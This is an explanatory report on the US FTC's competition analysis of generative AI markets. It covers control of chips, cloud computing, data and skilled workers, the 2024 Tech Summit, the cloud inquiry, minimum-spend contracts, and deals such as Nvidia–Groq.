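# The US Federal Trade Commission's competition analysis of generative AI markets

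## What FTC staff argued and what standing their work has

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that protects consumers and, alongside the Department of Justice, enforces competition law. On June 29, 2023, its staff published *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* on the agency's technology blog. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns learned in large datasets. Staff argued that if one company or a handful control the things every developer of generative AI needs, those companies may be able to use that control to weaken competition in AI itself.

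The argument breaks into four steps:

1. Generative AI needs certain inputs. Staff named data, skilled workers and compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs models, which comes mostly from specialised chips.
2. A few firms control one or more of these inputs, or may come to.
3. Those firms can use their control to hold back rivals in the markets for AI models and products.
4. If generative AI becomes a tool that much of business depends on, whoever controls its inputs gains influence over a large part of the economy.

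These steps need different kinds of support. The first is close to a plain technical fact. The second is empirical, and the answer may well differ between chips, data and people. The argument depends most on the third, which has a gap, because a firm that can squeeze its rivals doesn't necessarily have a reason to. The seller of a scarce input may earn more by selling to everybody. The fourth depends on how widely people take up AI, though FTC staff could already point to products with hundreds of millions of users. Someone could accept the first two steps and still reject the conclusion. Staff accordingly wrote about what firms "may" or "could" do, and they accused no AI developer or cloud company of breaking the law.

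### Stages of training and layers of the stack

How much the inputs matter depends on how developers build a model. In pre-training, the costly first stage, a developer trains a model on a very large dataset to produce a base model with broad competence in a domain such as language. In the staff's example, a pre-trained model given half a sentence about a family taking their pet goat somewhere might complete it with "park", "vet" or "farm". Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that adapts the base model to a task, such as answering a user who wants to know where to take the goat. A developer may then add instructions, for instance to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. One company can do all of this, or different companies can handle different stages.

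Pre-training accounts for most of the expense. Fine-tuning uses smaller datasets, and a technique called low-rank adaptation lets developers do it on consumer-grade graphics chips. But fine-tuning requires a base model. A startup that wants to sell an assistant for accountants has to make a deal with a company that owns a base model, pay to pre-train its own, or use an openly published one. Staff feared that the expense of pre-training would leave a few incumbents in control of the best base models. They did not claim this was inevitable, and they named developments that might prevent it, including better open models and smaller models that cost less to train.

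The other term is the AI stack, the layers on which an AI product depends. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, described them at an FTC event in January 2024 (transcript in FTC, 2024). An application such as ChatGPT runs on a model, the model runs in the cloud, on computers that a provider rents out over the internet, and the cloud runs on chips. Sitaraman argued that concentration increases at each layer down. A firm near the bottom therefore sells to customers who have few other suppliers to choose from. Some of these firms also compete with their own customers further up, and the usual example is a cloud provider with its own AI products.

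### What the law allows

Holding a scarce input is not in itself unlawful. A company may have the best chips or the largest dataset because it built something that people wanted, and the FTC can't penalise it for that. Staff conceded that "simply having large amounts of data is not unlawful". To bring a competition case, the agency needs something more, such as unlawful conduct in getting or using the input, or a merger that harms competition.

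The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". The FTC (2025) says this phrase covers any conduct that would violate the Sherman Act, the original antitrust statute, or the Clayton Act, which among other things prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. How much further the ban reaches is disputed. In 2015 the FTC said it would apply Section 5 using the Sherman Act's "rule of reason", which tests whether a restraint on trade is economically reasonable. In November 2022, under Chair Lina Khan, it dropped that limit. Its new policy statement covered tactics that tend to reduce competition and that give a firm an advantage by means other than competing on the merits.

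The wider reading matters because some of the conduct that worried staff, such as a cloud provider giving better terms to an AI developer it has invested in, could be hard to challenge under the older statutes. Business groups dislike this reading, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) that ambiguous criteria raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition. Interest in the power has nonetheless continued since Khan's time as chair. Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, laid out an ambitious plan in September 2026 to use Section 5 on its own, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*, although the agency has rarely done so over the decades. With so little precedent, a case about AI inputs that relied on this authority alone would be somewhat risky.

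A case also takes a long time to resolve. After an investigation, the commissioners may issue a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or has broken it. The company can settle without admitting liability. If it contests the complaint, FTC lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the decision to the commissioners, and the company can then challenge a final order in a federal appeals court. For mergers, the Commission has mainly asked a court for an injunction to pause the deal while the case proceeds.

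The June 2023 post lists fifteen staff contributors and no vote by the commissioners. Reuters' *US antitrust enforcer says generative AI 'raises competition concerns'* (2023) described it the same day as the work of staff in two offices. By contrast, the commissioners adopted the 2022 policy statement by a vote of 3 to 1, with a written dissent. Companies could learn from the post what the people who investigate them were thinking about, but they had no duty to change anything because of it, and a judge would have no reason to treat it as a finding.

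### How the FTC gathers evidence

The FTC gathers information in several ways, some more reliable than others. A request for information (RFI) is a public invitation to comment. Replying is voluntary, so the replies come from whoever has a motive to write.

In a 6(b) study, named after a section of the FTC Act, the Commission orders companies to answer specific questions about their business and their relations with other firms. A company can petition to narrow or cancel the order, but if it still hasn't complied thirty days after a notice of default, it owes a penalty for each further day. The study needs no law enforcement purpose, and receiving an order doesn't mean a company is accused of anything.

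When investigating a possible violation, FTC staff can use a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, to obtain documents, testimony and written answers. On November 21, 2023, the Commission made these demands easier for staff to issue in AI investigations, according to *Antitrust Agencies Identify Generative AI Concerns*, an article from the US law firm Morgan Lewis.

The FTC has since made compulsory demands of AI developers on another subject. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. ("Subpoena" is probably loose usage because, by the FTC's own account, its consumer protection bureau may use only civil investigative demands when investigating unfair or deceptive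 practices.) The demands, as reported, did not concern control of chips, cloud computing or any other input.

### From the cloud inquiry to the partnership report

The work on AI inputs ran from early 2023 to the last weeks of Khan's term:

- **March 2023.** The FTC opened an RFI on the business practices of cloud computing providers. Staff cited it three months later to support their remarks on the cloud.
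- **June 29, 2023.** Staff published the post on generative AI.
- **January 25, 2024.** The agency held a Tech Summit on AI. On the same day it launched a 6(b) study of investments and partnerships between AI developers and major cloud providers.
- **January 2025.** Staff reported on those partnerships. The FTC lists statements by two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, who each concurred in part and dissented in part.

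The summit was a half-day online event, open to the public. Stephanie Nguyen, then the FTC's chief technologist, introduced three panels, which covered chips and cloud infrastructure, then data and models, then consumer applications. The last panel had the least to do with inputs. It covered how companies deploy AI in products and how this benefits and harms consumers. Its speakers were a technologist from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the journalist Karen Hao, the founder of a consumer AI startup and a lawyer from the privacy group EPIC.

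The FTC's programme for the summit's three panels lists a British regulator, academics, founders, reporters and campaigners, but nobody from Nvidia, OpenAI or the largest cloud companies. The panelist with the closest ties to those companies was a consultant on Amazon cloud bills, who disclosed paid relationships with Amazon's cloud business and Google. This limits the summit's value as evidence, since the firms whose conduct was in question gave no account of it there. Alex Gaynor, the FTC technologist who moderated the first panel, acknowledged that its members did not hold "all of the perspectives in the world".

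Khan began her own remarks by saying that AI might open up markets, or a handful of dominant firms might take control of the key tools, and that policy would decide which. She relied mostly on historical examples. She said that US Steel, Alcoa, IBM, AT&T and Boeing had all argued that their market power was good for America, and that Boeing's decline after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas showed how concentrating production also concentrates risk. She also said that in the mid-2000s a few web companies had bought or locked out the firms that threatened them, and officials had been too slow to see it. These analogies explain why the FTC wanted to move early, but they don't establish that anyone in AI had done something wrong.

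Khan twice said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Her claim is that antitrust and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, without a new statute. By the same reasoning, AI companies keep the ordinary defences, and a firm that holds a scarce input is no more liable than it would be in any other industry.

Khan then set out three principles. The FTC would look at how business models shape incentives, because model training could give companies another reason to collect personal data. It would hold liable whichever firm in the stack drives or enables the lawbreaking and is best able to stop it. Its remedies would go as far as making companies delete models built on unlawfully collected data. Khan's examples, on robocalls, money transfers, facial recognition in shops and the sale of location data, were all consumer protection cases.

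The written version that the FTC published includes a further principle, missing from the transcript, about bottlenecks in the stack, and this is the one that takes up the June 2023 argument. Khan wrote that firms that control cloud infrastructure or graphics chips might impose coercive terms, charge extractive fees or deepen their existing advantages. She also wrote that the job of antitrust is to guard against "bottlenecks achieved through illegal tactics" and against the unlawful abuse of monopoly power. A bottleneck that a company gained lawfully and doesn't abuse fits neither description.

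### The agency since 2025

Ferguson became chair in 2025. That March, President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress may not restrict the president to removing FTC commissioners "for cause". The decision overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the agency as now just as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

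Ferguson also sees a different danger in AI markets. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported his response after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. Ferguson said that companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect incumbents. He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Khan's staff had looked for such barriers in the control of chips, cloud computing and data. The two concerns are compatible, but an agency with limited staff would focus on different targets depending on which it prioritized.

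Despite the change, the FTC's archive page for June 2023 still listed the 2023 post in late August 2026, though this doesn't mean that Ferguson agrees with it. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, counted at least three other AI posts by Khan's staff from the same period that the agency had taken down. At the end of 2025, the FTC's list of technology posts from 2023 was down to four, including the June post and the staff summary of the cloud inquiry.

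## Chips and cloud computing

Compute is a barrier to entry mainly because pre-training costs so much. According to the FTC transcript of the January 2024 summit, Corey Quinn, a consultant on Amazon cloud bills, said that an Amazon executive had a week earlier put the cost of a training server at roughly a third of a million dollars and the cost of one internal training run at $65 million. Quinn thought hardly any startup could raise that much. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) cite an estimate of $40 million for the final training run of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They add that the total may be much higher, because developers also use compute for trial and error beforehand. Both worked at the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of large technology companies.

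Most newcomers therefore rent computing power. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, said at a panel on cloud computing in May 2023 that renting used to make entry easier. With the previous generation of cloud services, a student with a credit card could turn a master's project into a company in a couple of months, because Amazon supplied all the infrastructure. Weber worried that AI would be different, because both computing power and data get cheaper to use at very large scale, which favours companies that are already large (FTC, 2023).

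The companies that rent out compute depend on a narrower set of suppliers. Ganesh Sitaraman, the law professor who described the AI stack at the summit, said that three main companies provide cloud services, one predominates in designing the most advanced chips, one predominates in manufacturing them, and only one makes the photolithography equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. He didn't name the last three, but they are Nvidia, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. He expected the usual problems of monopoly to follow, such as higher prices, worse service and favouritism towards a firm's own products. His count is fair, but it doesn't measure how hard the three cloud companies compete with each other.

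A shortage made the dependence worse. Quinn put the price of an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, at about $30,000 and said that back orders stretched into years. He said that Nvidia's allocation of chips was a "black box" to outsiders and that every small cloud company offering them had founders with old ties to Nvidia. Those ties are suggestive, but Nvidia couldn't meet demand and had to turn some customers away, and Quinn had no documents showing that it chose customers to harm anyone. Older chips are a poor substitute. Vipra and Myers West cite an estimate that the best AI chips are usually 33 times more cost-effective than trailing ones because they use much less energy.

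### Chip startups and the Nvidia–Arm merger

Dave Rauchwerk, who had founded a chip company, told the summit why few investors would back new ones despite the high margins on AI chips. A chip startup's best customers are the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, because an order for one data centre can be enough to make the startup succeed. But Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had begun making their own chips. A founder therefore has to tell investors that the startup will compete with the most valuable companies in the world, and that those companies may never buy from it. Rauchwerk counted about 5,000 venture capitalists investing in AI startups and only 300 in semiconductor startups.

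Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Quinn said that even hobbyists used other chips only to prove it could be done. Rauchwerk agreed that CUDA gave Nvidia real protection. He had also pointed out that Argonne National Laboratory had a range of chips from startups, but that cloud providers weren't offering them. If he is right, ordinary developers had nowhere to rent some chips that worked well enough for a national laboratory.

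Rauchwerk's account is complicated by the fact that a cloud company that makes its own chips closes off a customer to startups but also gives itself and its tenants an alternative to Nvidia, which few other companies can afford to attempt. Quinn dismissed Amazon's AI chips because Amazon didn't mention them when discussing its own generative AI services, but that judgement was soon out of date. By 2025 Anthropic was using Amazon's and Google's chips alongside Nvidia's. The same conduct that hurts chip startups may well lower the price of compute for AI developers, and an enforcer would have to decide which effect matters more.

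Rauchwerk also said that a hyperscaler with its own chips can look into their memory, see what its customers are running and work out what to build next, which he called "innovation surveillance". This would be a serious charge if there were evidence for it, but he gave no example of a cloud company doing it.

Rauchwerk asked when a leader that "gets there by fair means over 30 years" becomes anti-competitive. Size alone does not make a company anti-competitive under US law, but a merger can give the FTC grounds to act. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, for $40 billion. The FTC sued in December 2021. Khan said in remarks that the FTC reprinted after the summit that staff had concluded the deal would have given one of the largest chip companies control over technology its rivals needed to develop competing chips.

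Nvidia abandoned the merger in February 2022, before any judge had ruled, so the FTC never had to prove its theory, although Khan said the lawsuit "blocked" the deal. Khan also pointed out that both companies prospered afterwards, with Nvidia still leading in AI chips and Arm listed on the stock market at a higher multiple of expected earnings. This makes it hard to argue that stopping the deal did much damage, but it doesn't show what Nvidia would have done with Arm. Nvidia's lead in AI came from its graphics chips and software, which were not at issue in the case. Merger law also applies less clearly to deals like Nvidia's with the chip startup Groq, in which Nvidia licensed technology and hired executives without buying the company.

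### What the cloud inquiry asked and heard

The FTC's *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* contained twenty questions, ten on market power and ten on security. Staff asked how far customers could negotiate their contracts and how providers encouraged them to buy everything in one place. One question was whether AI products depend on the cloud where they are built or can run on any cloud. Another was what it costs to switch providers, use several at once, or move data between them. In the post that launched the inquiry, FTC staff explained that they were asking about competition because customers with few providers to choose from may have to accept worse terms, and because complicated prices make it difficult to compare offers or control spending. They added that the way providers design their services may make it harder to switch or to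 combine services from several providers.

The FTC received 102 comments, most of which addressed competition. According to the FTC staff summary, the most common complaints were about software licences, fees for moving data out, and contracts that commit customers to a minimum spend. Staff grouped the commenters' arguments but did not test them, and found no violation by any provider. They ended with questions, including whether there were signs "that cloud markets are functioning less than fully competitively".

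**Software licences.** Some cloud providers also sell software that businesses already rely on, and commenters said that certain providers restrict the use of their software on other companies' clouds. Frédéric Jenny, a French competition economist, gave the May 2023 panel two examples from a survey of customers. From 2019, Microsoft made Office 365 users buy their licences again if they stored their data on another company's cloud, and Oracle's restrictions could raise the cost of its software tenfold on a rival's infrastructure. Jenny disclosed that a trade group of European cloud providers, which compete with Microsoft, had commissioned his report. The FTC could check complaints about licensing more easily than most because licence terms are written down, and Weber urged it to compare the terms across providers. Licensing has since come up in the FTC's wider investigation of Microsoft.

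Cloud providers charge customers egress fees for moving data out of their clouds, and some also charge for moving data within them. Salil Deshpande, a venture investor with stakes on both sides of the dispute, told the panel that Amazon charged for transfers between its data centre zones when a customer used another company's service, but not when the customer used Amazon's own. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had also studied egress fees. Its director of economics, Tania Van den Brande, told the summit that the fees become expensive for customers who run systems across several clouds, and that Ofcom had referred the market to the UK competition authority for an in-depth investigation.

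Quinn, who was otherwise harsh about the cloud companies, thought people overstated the importance of egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. Moving data out cost about as much as storing it there for four months, which he called high but not egregious. In his experience, customers stay because switching can take years and every new vendor must pass procurement and security checks. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each waived egress fees for customers who were leaving altogether. If Quinn is right, the waivers probably enabled few customers to leave. They also didn't help customers who wanted to stay with one provider and send some work to another, which was a large part of Ofcom's concern.

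An investor can fund an AI startup with cloud credits, which the startup may spend only on the investor's own cloud. Weber thought investing in AI startups was smart business for cloud companies, but he objected to their doing it with credits. A startup that relies on one provider's credits fits its models to that provider's systems, the two develop together, and moving gets harder each year. He feared that AI would become an industry of "walled gardens", as people in the 1990s had expected of the web, with separate webs for Netscape and Explorer. The web didn't split, partly because it had open protocols, which he thought AI lacked. Credits are also a cheap way for a startup to get scarce compute, and they do little harm if the startup can move its models when the credits run out. Whether it can is mostly an engineering question that can't be answered from the comments.

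### How a minimum spend contract can shut out a rival

In a minimum spend contract, the provider gives a discount to a customer who commits to spending a set amount. Deshpande described an Amazon programme that gave large discounts to customers who committed to spending a million dollars, at first only on Amazon's own products. Discounts usually help buyers, so it isn't obvious how one could harm competition.

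Suppose a customer needs cloud services with a list price of $10 million. Its provider takes 20% off everything if the customer buys at least $9 million of services at list price, so buying everything there costs $8 million. If the customer moves services listed at $3 million to a rival, the remaining $7 million falls below the threshold and the customer pays full price for it. To match the original total of $8 million, the rival has to charge $1 million for the services listed at $3 million.

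The rival must in effect make up for the discount on all the work it isn't doing. How much this hurts depends on how much of the work it can win:

| Work moved to the rival, at list price | Paid to the first provider | Most the rival can charge | Rival's discount from list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $7.2 million | $0.8 million | 20% |
| $2 million | $8 million | nothing | 100% |
| $3 million | $7 million | $1 million | 67% |
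| $5 million | $5 million | $3 million | 40% |
| $10 million | nothing | $8 million | 20% |

The discount is ordinary price competition if a rival can compete for the whole contract, because the rival then only has to match the 20%. It is also harmless if the customer can move a small job without dropping below the threshold, as in the first row. The middle rows are a concern only if something ties most of the customer's work to its present provider. The complaints are relevant here because restrictive licences and years-long migrations limit how much work a rival can bid for, and any egress fee further reduces the little that the rival can charge.

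The discount's effect on rivals also depends on the cost of the work. If the first provider keeps the disputed $3 million of work, it collects $8 million instead of $7 million, so that work brings in only $1 million more. If the work costs less than $1 million, an equally efficient rival could match the offer, and the customer gets a good price. If it costs $1.5 million, the same rival would lose $500,000 by matching. The provider may also have an innocent reason for the discount, since committed demand makes data centres easier to plan. A comment that only describes the contract cannot show which case applies, and the staff summary contains no such cost figures.

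### Whether the cloud is a market of its own

Vipra and Myers West argued in their RFI comment that concentration in the cloud causes concentration in AI. They said Amazon, Google and Microsoft have an advantage in AI because everyone else depends on them for compute. While chips are scarce, those companies also have a reason to keep them for their own models or for developers they have invested in. Vipra and Myers West asked the FTC to explore "structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies and their AI products. At the summit, Sitaraman suggested one such intervention, a rule restricting which lines of business one company may run. He also suggested requiring providers to treat all customers on similar terms.

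The FTC describes a real incentive for companies to withhold chips from competitors, but it offers little evidence that any did so. It cites a report that Microsoft had rationed AI hardware among its own teams, which shows a shortage but not that Microsoft withheld chips from competitors. The FTC gives better support for its 2023 claim that open models did little to reduce dependence on large companies' computing power. The largest self-supervised model built purely in academia had used 1% of the compute of the largest industry model, and the best open model at the time had been trained on Amazon's cloud.

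NetChoice (2023), a trade association of internet companies whose members include Amazon and Google, denied that the cloud is a separate market. It argued that cloud services are one way for customers to meet their computing needs and so belong to the broader market for information technology services. If a court in an antitrust case counts the servers that companies own and run themselves, the hyperscalers' shares shrink, which weakens the inference that they have market power. The argument is reasonably convincing for a retailer choosing where to keep its stock records, but much less so for a startup that needs thousands of AI chips for a few months, because buying them isn't a realistic alternative.

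Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School gave the May 2023 panel a different reason for doubt, suggesting that basic cloud infrastructure might be on its way to becoming a commodity. In a 2022 survey of a couple of thousand companies, about 80% used Amazon's cloud, 80% used Microsoft's, and 40% to 50% used Google's. The survey shows that most customers have a second provider to turn to for new projects, but not that they could move existing work, which Quinn thought almost nobody did.

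Jenny, an economist whose survey had just supplied complaints against Microsoft, nevertheless cautioned against assuming that separate products are always better for customers. European authorities had once made Microsoft sell Windows without its media player, and nobody wanted that version. He said competition authorities still lacked a good method for distinguishing a bundle that customers like from one designed to exclude rivals.

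### Chips and cloud in late 2026

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure services, down from 29% a year earlier. Microsoft had 19%, down from 20%, and Google had 16%, up from 13%. Amazon lost share mostly to Google, and the three companies' combined share fell only from 62% to 61%. The market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion for the quarter. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, entered the ranking with 3%, and Anthropic entered with 2%, level with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI.

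New companies have been able to enter the cloud business, including some AI developers that once only rented computing power. Synergy's chief analyst expected many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Their entry may also have no effect on competition in the chip market. Rauchwerk described CoreWeave in 2024 as "just a giant Nvidia cloud", and a developer that leaves Amazon for such a company still depends on Nvidia's chips. The stock of chips has nevertheless grown greatly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May. The leading developers used less than half of it, though OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their share quickly.

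In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He credited better algorithms. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal on how to pace AI development and is not about competition. But the disclosure might seem to undercut the competition concern, because if good models need less compute than outsiders believed, the barrier to entry is lower too.

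An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Some Claude models used far fewer operations, but most startups still can't afford a sum around that size, which also leaves out experiments and the cost of serving users. Better algorithms also help most the company that has them. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers and that compute remains an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A newcomer without Anthropic's methods would need more compute to get the same results.

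FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in August 2026 that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to name a number. Frequent releases are good evidence of rivalry among companies that already have compute, but weaker evidence that new companies could enter the market.

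Ferguson saw the larger risks in chips, electricity and construction. He said existing monopolies in those markets might squeeze AI developers, or a company might gain control of a chokepoint through acquisitions. Khan's staff had made a similar argument about inputs in 2023, but Ferguson added electricity and construction. His list, as reported, did not include cloud computing.

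## Data, skilled workers and open models

Developers need training data as well as chips, and FTC staff thought in 2023 that incumbents would get it more easily than newcomers. An established company may have collected data from its users for years, especially if it owns a large platform, and it has probably built better tools for scraping the web. Staff expected newcomers to struggle most in fields such as health care and finance, which are more heavily regulated and have little widely available data. They added that even a company that collects data responsibly can gain an advantage that keeps others out.

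They also described a feedback loop in which the first model on the market interacts with more users over a longer time, its developer uses those interactions to improve it, and the better model attracts more users. The weak point is using the interactions to improve the model, because a chatbot conversation often ends with no sign of whether the answer was right, whereas a click on a search result shows which result the user wanted. Coding tools are probably an exception, because their developers may be able to see whether users kept the code.

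### What the summit's panel added

At the January 2024 summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued that data can be scarce even though it is everywhere. According to the FTC transcript, she said that the valuable datasets were those curated by hand and those from niche fields. She said large technology companies had a decade of user data and almost unlimited money for more labelling, but she didn't know whether they shared this data with the AI startups they invested in.

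Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist for neural networks at the software company Databricks, was more optimistic about raw data. He said developers were using free sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub to build models that competed with the industry's best. But he, too, thought hand-labelled data was one of the most expensive inputs. Meta had put its Llama 2 model through 14 rounds of human feedback after training. At one or two weeks a round, that takes three to six months. Frankle doubted that a small startup in a hurry would wait that long or spend the millions of dollars required.

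Kak and Frankle therefore agreed on more than it first appears. If the scarce data is the kind people have to label, a newcomer with enough money can pay them to label it. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, explained that newcomers might not get that money because investors hesitated to back anyone who competed with OpenAI or worked in an area OpenAI might enter. One startup had raised money to build customised chatbots, and then OpenAI announced the same product.

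The writer Cory Doctorow warned against using copyright law to protect creative workers from AI. He argued that if developers needed a licence for everything they trained on, they would buy it from publishers, and the workers would be no safer. He cited Apple's offer of $50 million to news organisations. Doctorow was concerned about wages, but the example is also relevant to competition because few startups could match such an offer.

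An incumbent can't always use the data it holds. In its summary of the panel, the FTC repeated a warning that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms of service to allow more uses of data it has already collected. Incumbents may therefore need fresh consent to train models on some of the data that staff counted as an advantage.

### Whether data keeps newcomers out

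*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues the opposite. It treats data as a capital cost like any other, and counts a cost as a barrier to entry only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be if the government intervened. By that definition, most of what FTC staff described is an ordinary business expense. The definition is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the staff's worry that few companies could afford the expense.

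The record of market entry is better evidence. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of the models from Google and Meta, but by November 2024 sixteen labs had models that beat it. Google had user data from billions of people, yet its chatbot had 13.5% of the market in January 2025, behind ChatGPT with 59.5% and Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, with 14.3%. This suggests that existing user data did not decide the outcome.

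These figures are weaker evidence against the feedback loop. One developer's models powered almost three-quarters of chatbot use, which is roughly what one would expect if the loop worked. The Mercatus paper argues that people don't choose a chatbot for its number of users, as they do a social network, and that feedback from a large user base matters less as models specialise. Its example is facial recognition in a large city, where 100,000 varied faces make better training data than a million faces of one race or gender. The example is sound, but a large and varied user base should help general-purpose chatbots more than other products.

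The paper goes too far in saying that GPT-4 learned entirely from data publicly available on the web. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report that it had also licensed data from third parties.

Synthetic data, which a model or other program generates, could replace some of the data newcomers lack. The Mercatus paper acknowledges that models can deteriorate if developers rely too much on synthetic data. This is less of a problem where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no search engine or social network to draw on for data, released R1, a model that had learned to reason largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The method suits mathematics and code much better than medicine, where checking an answer may take an expert or a clinical trial.

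The cost of published text is harder to predict. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, and startups can buy books too. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies, an amount few startups could survive paying.

Search data seems to be a more serious obstacle. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to share some of it with qualified rivals, a ruling now on appeal, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). In April 2026 the European Commission proposed that Google give rivals, including chatbot providers, anonymised data on rankings, queries and clicks. Neither measure would have much point if competitors could easily gather such data themselves. The Commission is also investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers whose content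 it uses in AI search features. Kak had warned at the summit that large companies might use their power over publishers in this way.

### Non-compete clauses

Few people know how to build a large model, and FTC staff feared that powerful companies would keep them from moving to competitors. A non-compete clause does this directly, because the employee agrees not to join or start a competing business for a set time after leaving. Palazzolo said that investors favoured founders who had worked at OpenAI or Google, so a non-compete clause that stops such a person from leaving may also stop a startup from raising money.

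The 2023 post pointed to a rule on non-competes that the FTC had proposed that January. The Commission adopted the final rule, a ban on nearly all non-competes, in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, about two weeks before it was due to take effect, ruling that the FTC had no authority to issue it. In September 2025, under Ferguson, the agency dropped its appeal and turned to challenging non-competes case by case.

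The loss of the rule probably matters less for AI than for other industries. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia are based, already refuses to enforce nearly all non-competes against employees, so many of the researchers FTC staff had in mind were free to join a competitor.

### Acquihires and the Nvidia–Groq deal

That freedom makes a different problem possible, the acquihire, in which a company hires a startup's key people, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the startup. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that Silicon Valley had done this since at least the 2000s, but on a small scale, often for a handful of engineers. Recent deals have run to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

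Microsoft hired its top AI executive through a $650 million deal with the startup Inflection, which the companies described as a licence fee, according to a January 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, lists two similar deals. Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired its co-founders, and Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder to lead Meta's AI work. Scale prepared training data, so Meta gained a stake in a supplier of a scarce input as well as an executive.

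Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a model after training. Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026), both Democrats, wrote to Nvidia that it had about 90% of the market for high-end data centre graphics chips but faced more competition in inference. In 2024, one of Groq's investors had claimed that customers found Groq's chips much faster and cheaper than Nvidia's. The investor stood to gain from that claim, but OpenAI was reportedly considering the chips too.

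On December 24, 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology non-exclusively, so Groq could still license it to others. Nvidia also hired Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, as well as Groq's president and other staff. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Bloomberg Law reported that day in *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025).

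Press reports put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's annual report gives $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Of this, Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to identifiable assets. US accounting rules allow goodwill only when a company acquires a business, and goodwill includes the value of an experienced workforce. Nvidia therefore accounted for the licence and the hiring as the purchase of a business. Merger law has its own definitions, so this doesn't settle the legal question, but it makes the deal hard to describe as mainly a licence.

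In March 2026 Nvidia announced an inference processor that used Groq's technology. Warren and Blumenthal also cite a report that OpenAI's talks with Groq ended after the licence deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. These events are the closest thing to evidence of harm, although OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway. The senators argue that the licence is worth less to anyone else now that the engineers who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia.

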